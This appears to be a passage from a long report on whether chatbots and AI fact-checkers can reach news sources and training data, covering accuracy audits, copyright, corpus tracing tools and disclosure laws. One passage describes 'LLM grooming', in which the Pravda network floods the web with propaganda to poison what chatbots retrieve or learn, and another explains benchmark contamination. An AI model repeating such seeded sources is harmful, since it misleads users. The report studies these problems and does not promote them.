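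### When the chatbot and the checker miss the same source

A checker is most useful when it can read what the chatbot could not. Invented numbers show why.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 (20%) wrong. A checker finds the source needed to judge 80% of the answers and catches every error among them. It misses the source for 40 of the 200 wrong answers, so 4% of all answers are errors that get through.

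Now suppose the same publishers block both the chatbot and the checker. The chatbot made many of its 200 mistakes because it could not read the source that would have settled the question, and the checker cannot read it either. If the checker finds the source for only 40% of the wrong answers, it misses the other 120, and 12% of all claims still contain errors.

- Separate gaps: 0.20 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.04
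- Shared gaps: 0.20 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.12

The checker's average performance can hide this problem. If it finds the source for 720 of the 800 correct answers and 80 of the 200 wrong ones, it still finds 80% of sources overall. A newsroom testing it on a random set of claims would see the same score in both cases, although three times as many errors get through in the second.

The harm is smaller if the checker reports that it could not verify a claim. If it flagged 100 of the 120 missed errors for a person to review, only 20 would pass unnoticed. But the checker has to detect when its evidence is too weak, and the one in the Wikipedia experiment often did not.

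Chatbots and checkers can also share mistakes about pages that both can read. Pavlíček and colleagues describe research on 71 models that answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, and other research found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In Pavlíček and colleagues' own experiment, using an auditing model from a different family did not make the results more independent.

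All this makes shared blind spots plausible, but the 40% in the example is invented. To measure the real figure, researchers would need to know which sources each system could open for each claim, and audits of chatbots rarely record that.

### Blocked pages and misread pages

Audits have found many errors in chatbots' answers, and the most informative ones give reasons to doubt that blocked sources are the main cause.

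The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026 for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated policies or figures as current. Others gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Government websites publish most such rules openly, so these errors probably came from poor searching or reading rather than blocked access to newspapers.

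NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sites. The researchers chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread. They asked six chatbots with web access two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

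NPR also ran the questions through search engines. It counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By a similar standard, chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results failed more often. Microsoft says its summaries draw on search results, so missing pages are unlikely to explain why summaries did worse than the links below them. Google objected that the questions were unrepresentative and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context.

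NewsGuard's own audits use false claims that are spreading in the news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated ten such claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) gives a rate of 35% for ten chatbots in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The claims change with the news between rounds, so small differences in the rate mean little.

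Blocking does not explain the 2025 increase well, because the share of reputable news sites that blocked GPTBot barely changed between May 2024 and May 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points instead to chatbots becoming less likely to decline a question and gaining access to the web.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger study with the BBC, published as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

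| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing, such as a link that does not support the claim | 31% |
| Accuracy | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

Broadcasters that normally block AI bots lifted their blocks during the test, and the questions included a request to use the broadcasters' own coverage where possible. The study is therefore good evidence that chatbots often misuse pages they are allowed to open. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment as if it were news, then linked to an unrelated video from *The Telegraph*.

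Some access problems remained during the test. Other publishers kept their blocks in place, and search indexes may have needed more time to collect the newly opened pages. But Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three had them in fewer than 25%. A gap that large probably reflects how Gemini handled sources more than which broadcasters it could reach.

Restricted access made one of Gemini's claims about Musk harder to check. Gemini attributed the claim to Wikipedia, which cited a paywalled *Le Monde* article. Journalists in the study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, so the journalists had little warning of which answers needed checking.

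The EBU was still citing these results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). It does not seem to have repeated the study, although all four companies have changed their products since.

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025) tested whether eight chatbots could identify news articles from excerpts, and also checked the publishers' crawling rules. The chatbots got more than 60% of 1,600 queries wrong across 20 publishers. None of the publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, yet Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Ten allowed Google's AI crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Perplexity Pro identified almost a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had refused its crawler.

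Permission to crawl therefore did not reliably predict whether those tools could find an article. The researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace, so the articles were not obscure. The tools are now too old for their error rates to describe current products.

### Propaganda or missing information?

If reliable sites block bots while propaganda sites allow them, propagandists might influence chatbots with little effort. Researchers disagree about how much of this is deliberate.

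Much of the dispute concerns the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to target chatbots more than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming," which means flooding the web with a story so that language models learn or retrieve it.

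Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, argue that missing information is a better explanation. A data void is a subject on which a search finds few credible pages. If the only pages that mention an obscure rumour belong to the Pravda network, a chatbot may cite them even if nobody set out to influence it. Working from Manchester and Bern, the researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. According to a summary by UTS (2025), an Australian university, 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

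Those rates are much lower than NewsGuard's, but the two teams used different prompts and chatbots. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* also describes itself as a small-scale analysis. It supports the claim that such citations are uncommon more strongly than the claim that nobody is trying to cause them.

The two explanations are compatible. Lawfare attributes some failures to deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems and others to false stories that spread through fringe sites until they filled a data void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. A propagandist who wants to influence a chatbot has good reason to choose a subject that few reliable outlets have covered.

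In a working paper reported by NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers in these cases. If so, publishers could reduce the influence of propaganda by leaving their fact-checks open to AI crawlers, even if the propaganda stayed online.

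None of these studies separates data voids where nobody has investigated from those where the investigators block bots. In the first hours after a false story appears, there may be no reliable article for a bot to find, so blocking matters more once somebody has debunked the story. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been debunked only in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found and summarised the debunking. If the site had blocked the chatbot, the chatbot might have found only the conspiracy theories.

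### Copies, licences and revenue

A fact-checker may not need the original article if the same facts appear elsewhere. In its second test, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked four models with web search about 140 Canadian articles from February 2026. The models' answers covered at least some of the distinctive reporting in 64% of cases for paywalled outlets and 70% for free ones. They usually found the facts in a free version, such as a news agency story. They sometimes cited the paywalled page and reproduced long passages, so the paywall may not have blocked them.

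This is the best evidence that restrictions harm fact-checking less than the number of closed sites suggests. But the standard for passing was low, since most of the answers that passed gave only a partial summary. A partial summary of the hospital story might mention financial trouble but leave out the $40 million. The researchers also conclude that a paywall protects reporting when no other outlet has a substitute for it, as with a local newspaper's investigation.

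If forty websites republish one agency report, a checker may mistake them for forty independent confirmations. Copies may also keep a mistake that the original publisher has corrected. Public records, such as the hospital's audited accounts, avoid some of these problems, but they may come out a year after the story, and they won't confirm what a nurse told the reporter about unpaid suppliers.

A licensed tool could read the newspaper's article directly and might therefore check claims better, but there is little evidence for this. The Tow Center found that licensing deals did not guarantee accurate citations, although *Time*, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. Even a better tool would not be an independent check if it belonged to the company whose chatbot made the claim. Full Fact argues that AI companies should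 not be "marking their own homework". An outside checker would need its own licence to read the same article.

Publishers can also argue that fact-checkers depend on reporting that selling access helps pay for. Suppose a newspaper with this income can afford 100 investigations a year, and checkers can find the main facts of 60 of them in copies or public records. Without the income, it publishes only 50, all openly accessible. Restricting access would then give checkers ten more investigations to use. But if they could find the main facts of only 30 in copies or public records, they would have 20 fewer than with open access.

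Nobody has measured how much publishers gain by restricting access or how much it hinders fact-checkers, and both probably vary with the size of the publisher. National newspapers sign most of the licensing deals, and other outlets often repeat their stories, so restricting access to them may raise a lot of money and hinder checkers only a little. A local newspaper may protect some subscriptions by blocking bots, but it has less chance of selling a licence, and its best stories are the ones a checker is least likely to find anywhere else.

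## Can outsiders find out what a model was trained on?

If a chatbot gets the hospital's debt wrong when it is not searching the web, its training corpus may not have included the newspaper's article, or the model may have trained on the article without retaining the figure. A licence would help only in the first case. Only someone who can search the corpus can tell which happened, and most developers keep theirs secret.

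Secrecy also makes test scores hard to interpret. Suppose a fact-checking test has 100 claims, and 30 of them were in the training data along with their verdicts. If the model remembers those 30 and gets 60% of the other 70 right, it scores 72%, although its accuracy on new claims is 60%. Engineers call this benchmark contamination. AI researchers and two policy groups told an appeals court in July 2026 that undisclosed training data can hide it, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

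Research on how much copyright restrictions weaken models has the same difficulty. The Norwegian team found that publishers' text added little to Mistral 7B, but could not tell whether this was because the model had already trained on similar material.

### How copyright hides data and exposes it

In 2020 the developer Shawn Presser released Books3, the collection of pirated books that Jia and Nagaraj later studied, so that people outside the large companies could train models on books. The research group EleutherAI added it to the Pile, an open corpus, and anyone could check whether a particular title was included. In August 2023 the website that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group.

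The takedown did not affect models that had already trained on the books, or copies that people had already downloaded. It made the collection harder to get for researchers who later wanted to check those models. But the authors had good reason to complain, because the file gave away complete books.

Disclosing sources can also attract lawsuits. Meta's paper on its first Llama model named Books3 as a source, and the authors who sued Meta in July 2023 cited the paper in their complaint. Meta's paper on Llama 2, which came out the same month, did not list its sources. Fear of lawsuits could explain the omission, but so could competition, since a list of sources is useful to rivals. Whatever the reason, when a developer withholds its sources, plaintiffs have to sue to get the kind of evidence that the first Llama paper provided.

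Once copyright holders have sued, a court can supervise an inspection of the training data. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the publishers' experts search its data on computers it controlled, under confidentiality rules, so the public learns only what appears in court filings. The publishers' lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested.

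Anthropic's settlement with authors produced a searchable public list of about 480,000 books, so authors could check whether they were owed money. The list covers books the company downloaded, but it does not show which of them any Claude model trained on.

### Searching an open corpus

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the training data for its OLMo models, which runs to trillions of tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the institute's researchers built to compare a model's answer with that data.

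OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine for exact runs of text of any length. Infini-gram stores a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there, so passages that begin with the same words are next to each other. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half where the phrase can't be, and repeats. Searching four trillion positions takes about 42 such steps.

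*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, illustrates the matching with an answer about the singer Celine Dion:

1. The tool splits the answer into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, it finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the corpus.
3. It trims the runs so that none of them breaks a word in two.
4. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

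The tool then retrieves documents that contain the remaining runs and ranks them by relevance. In the Dion example, the matches include "Born on March 30, 1968, in" and "Her career took off when she won the 1988".

Each match proves that those words were in the corpus, but not that the model learned Dion's birthday from that page, because many pages may contain the same words, including pages about other people born that day. The survey describes the process as identifying and attributing memorised content, which is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but too strong for a date. A match also does not show that the statement is true. If a blog in the corpus wrongly gave the hospital's debt as $4 million, OLMoTrace would match that figure as readily as the correct one.

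To prove that a document caused an answer, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, which costs too much for a large model. Some methods estimate a document's influence instead. *TRAK* (2023) tested its method by training a language model further on a set of abstracts and picking out the facts the model got right only afterwards. It then checked whether the method could find the abstracts that stated those facts.

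Failing to find a match proves little if the model has reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens because they rarely contained a changed name. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short pieces that many programs share. On these longer passages, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on how highly it ranked the true source.

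If the training corpus is open, an outsider can search it for the hospital's name instead of starting from the model's answer. If they find the article, the model trained on it and failed to retain the figure. If they find nothing about the debt under any likely wording, the model probably never saw it. They can also search for test questions to detect contamination. None of this works on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers have not released the training data.

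### Statistical tests on closed models

A model usually predicts text it was trained on slightly better than similar text it has not seen. Membership inference tests use this difference to estimate whether a particular document was in the training data. Most of them need the probability the model gives each token, which a chatbot's ordinary answers do not show.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a test that uses only the words a model predicts wrongly. Suppose the hospital article says the hospital owes money to "suppliers" and the model predicts "banks". If the model was trained on the article, it may still give "suppliers" a higher probability than it did before that training. The test therefore compares a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. It suits companies that adapt an open model to their own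 documents, but a newspaper that wants to know about a chatbot's original training has no earlier version to compare.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the signal from one document also gets weaker as developers train larger models on more text and repeat each text fewer times. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the corpus may overlap heavily with text inside it, while a paraphrased text in the corpus no longer matches the original. If the developer left out the newspaper's site but trained on a blog that copied three paragraphs of the article, a test may still identify the article as training data.

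In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several of these tests on models trained on the Pile, and most of the tests did barely better than guessing. The researchers could measure this because they knew what the Pile contained. Outsiders can't measure a test's error rate this way on a closed model, so a publisher has to assume that a rate from an open model also applies to the closed one.

Even a much better test could mislead a newspaper that runs it on its whole archive. Suppose the test detects 60% of the articles a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If the newspaper tests 10,000 articles, of which 500 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 300 articles and wrongly flag about 475.

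- Correctly flagged: 500 × 0.60 = 300
- Wrongly flagged: 9,500 × 0.05 = 475

About 61% of the flagged articles were never in the corpus. These rates are invented, but the problem arises whenever most of the documents tested were not used.

Newer tests combine weak signals from many documents to judge whether a developer used a whole collection. Such a test could give the newspaper good evidence that a company trained on its archive, but it would not establish whether the hospital story was included. The newspaper would also need comparable articles that the model cannot have seen. If it used newer ones, the test might only detect the model's poorer coverage of recent events.

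### What the AI Act's summaries contain

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025). Developers describe the model, list their data sources, and explain how they handled copyright opt-outs and illegal content. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that they can give less detail about licensed data.

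For crawled pages, the template has companies list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected, with a shorter list for small companies. A model could therefore be trained on a village newspaper's articles without the newspaper appearing in the summary, even if the summary is complete.

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report that an exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. Two of the three work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has kept counting summaries since the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

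| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models apparently missing one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 5 | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| December | 80 | 46 |

Enforcement probably explains part of the increase, though developers also kept releasing models that needed summaries. The lab calls its count of missing summaries preliminary. The count includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but Sol may not need a separate summary if it is built on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

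The newspaper could not have answered its question from the summaries published by August. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no developer named the specific websites it had crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl but not which snapshots. The snapshots are dated and public, so naming them would let the newspaper check whether the hospital article could have come from there. Some developers also left out the names of their crawlers, which site owners need in order to refuse them. Others used phrases such as "may use", so a reader could not tell whether the company had filtered the data.

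In its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness, meaning whether people can act on what it discloses.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
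| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab devised its own scoring system, and another group might grade the answers differently. But the best grades went mainly to small developers and public projects, several of which had already decided to be open about their data. So far, the law has made large companies publish a document but not identify much of what is in the corpus.

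That could change as enforcement continues. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. They contacted developers that had not published a summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a repeated request can be fined.

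### California's disclosure law

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* An illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the company collected it, but not whether it contained a particular drawing.

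OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published training data disclosures by the deadline in California's law, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The firm also notes that the law sets no specific penalty for noncompliance. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms without identifying datasets. Another law firm, Goodwin (2026), expects smaller developers to copy that approach.

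Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. xAI argues that the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models like its own, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. It also argues that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March, a federal judge refused to suspend the law. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* describes the decision as the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

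The summaries published so far would give a competitor little to copy. The trade secret objection would be stronger against a law that required companies to list every source and how much weight each received. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting disclosure, argues that technology companies hold an information monopoly over how their systems work. The existing summaries do little to reduce that monopoly.

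### The research exemption that failed

In 2024 researchers sought a temporary exemption from Section 1201, the American ban on bypassing access controls, because they feared that testing AI systems could violate it. These exemptions are available every three years.

To get an exemption, supporters must show that the ban is preventing lawful uses of some class of works, or probably will within three years. The U.S. Copyright Office takes petitions, several rounds of comments, and testimony, and consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, then advises the Librarian of Congress, who decides.

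Jonathan Weiss filed the petition so that researchers could study bias in generative AI and share their methods and findings, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Supporters wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" in general, including research on sexually explicit or infringing outputs. Shayne Longpre, whose team counted the refusals in robots.txt files, was among the academics who met with the Copyright Office to argue for this, according to the Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024).

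The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption. Her main reason, quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, was that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms" rather than from Section 1201. A company can close a researcher's account for breaking its terms, and an exemption from Section 1201 would not restore it. She also thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. NTIA took a different view. The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) stresses that a refusal is not a judgement on the value of the research.

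The researchers still benefited, because the Office said common AI research techniques do not violate Section 1201, Security Magazine reports. Casey Ellis, the founder of the security company Bugcrowd, took this to mean that researchers could use the techniques the Office had named without fear of that law. The Office's statement does not protect them from a company's terms of service. In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects companies with security researchers, tried to fill that gap with a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Adopting the promise is voluntary, so it is least useful with companies that want to avoid scrutiny.

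None of this would have opened a training corpus, because the exemption covered tests of AI systems, not access to their data. Another exemption comes closer, letting academic researchers bypass locks on films and books to build collections for computer analysis. The 2024 review extended access to researchers at other non-profit universities who want to use those collections for their own projects. The Register intends to recommend renewing the exemption, according to the Association of Research Libraries (ARL, 2026). A fact-checking charity would not qualify for access unless it worked through a non-profit university.

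The next review is under way. According to the US Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Register plans to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents contested. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to file evidence and opponents until 22 February 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

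In *Anti-Circumvention Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge*, an EFF article, Stoltz (2026) argues that fact-checking now depends on tools that can analyse huge amounts of online material. A review every three years is a slow way to protect such tools.

### Letting auditors in

An auditor could examine a corpus without publishing it, as the publishers' experts did at OpenAI. The AI Office has begun asking developers how much access they give outside evaluators, according to Euractiv, although its questions concern the models more than the training data.

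Creative Commons, which writes open copyright licences, goes further for academic work in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the Commission. It wants EU law to let researchers share the datasets they have mined so that others can repeat their results. It also wants a research exception that neither contracts nor technical barriers could override and that would allow partnerships with companies.

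Rightsholders can point to Books3 as a reason for caution. Once researchers share a dataset of full articles, anyone who obtains it can train on it, and publishers cannot get it back. A newspaper that sells access to its archive might also lose customers if companies could use the research exception through a university partner. These objections apply much less to an auditor who examines the data on the developer's own computers and takes away only the findings.

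Developers would still worry about trade secrets and personal data. Confidentiality rules, which courts already use when rival companies sue each other, deal with much of this. A developer could also withhold the text and let auditors query an index like infini-gram's. An auditor could ask how many documents contain the hospital's name next to "$40 million" and receive only a number. The developer would have to limit the number of queries, because someone who kept asking which word came next could reconstruct the article. The auditor would also have to confirm that the index covered the whole corpus and that the developer hadn't first removed documents it didn't want found.

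Legal liability is harder to deal with. If an auditor finds the hospital article in a corpus despite the newspaper's opt-out, the newspaper will want to know so that it can sue. A developer has little reason to admit auditors whose findings could lead to lawsuits. A rule that kept such findings secret would make developers more willing to cooperate, but it would also help them hide infringement from the people whose work they copied.

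Auditors could avoid part of this conflict by reporting only summary figures. They could publish what share of a corpus came from reputable news sites in each year, how much came from local newspapers, and how many questions from common tests appeared in it. Researchers could use those figures to study whether opt-outs have skewed the data, and developers would not have to reveal a list of articles. A newspaper would still have to go to court to find out whether the corpus included a particular story it had published.
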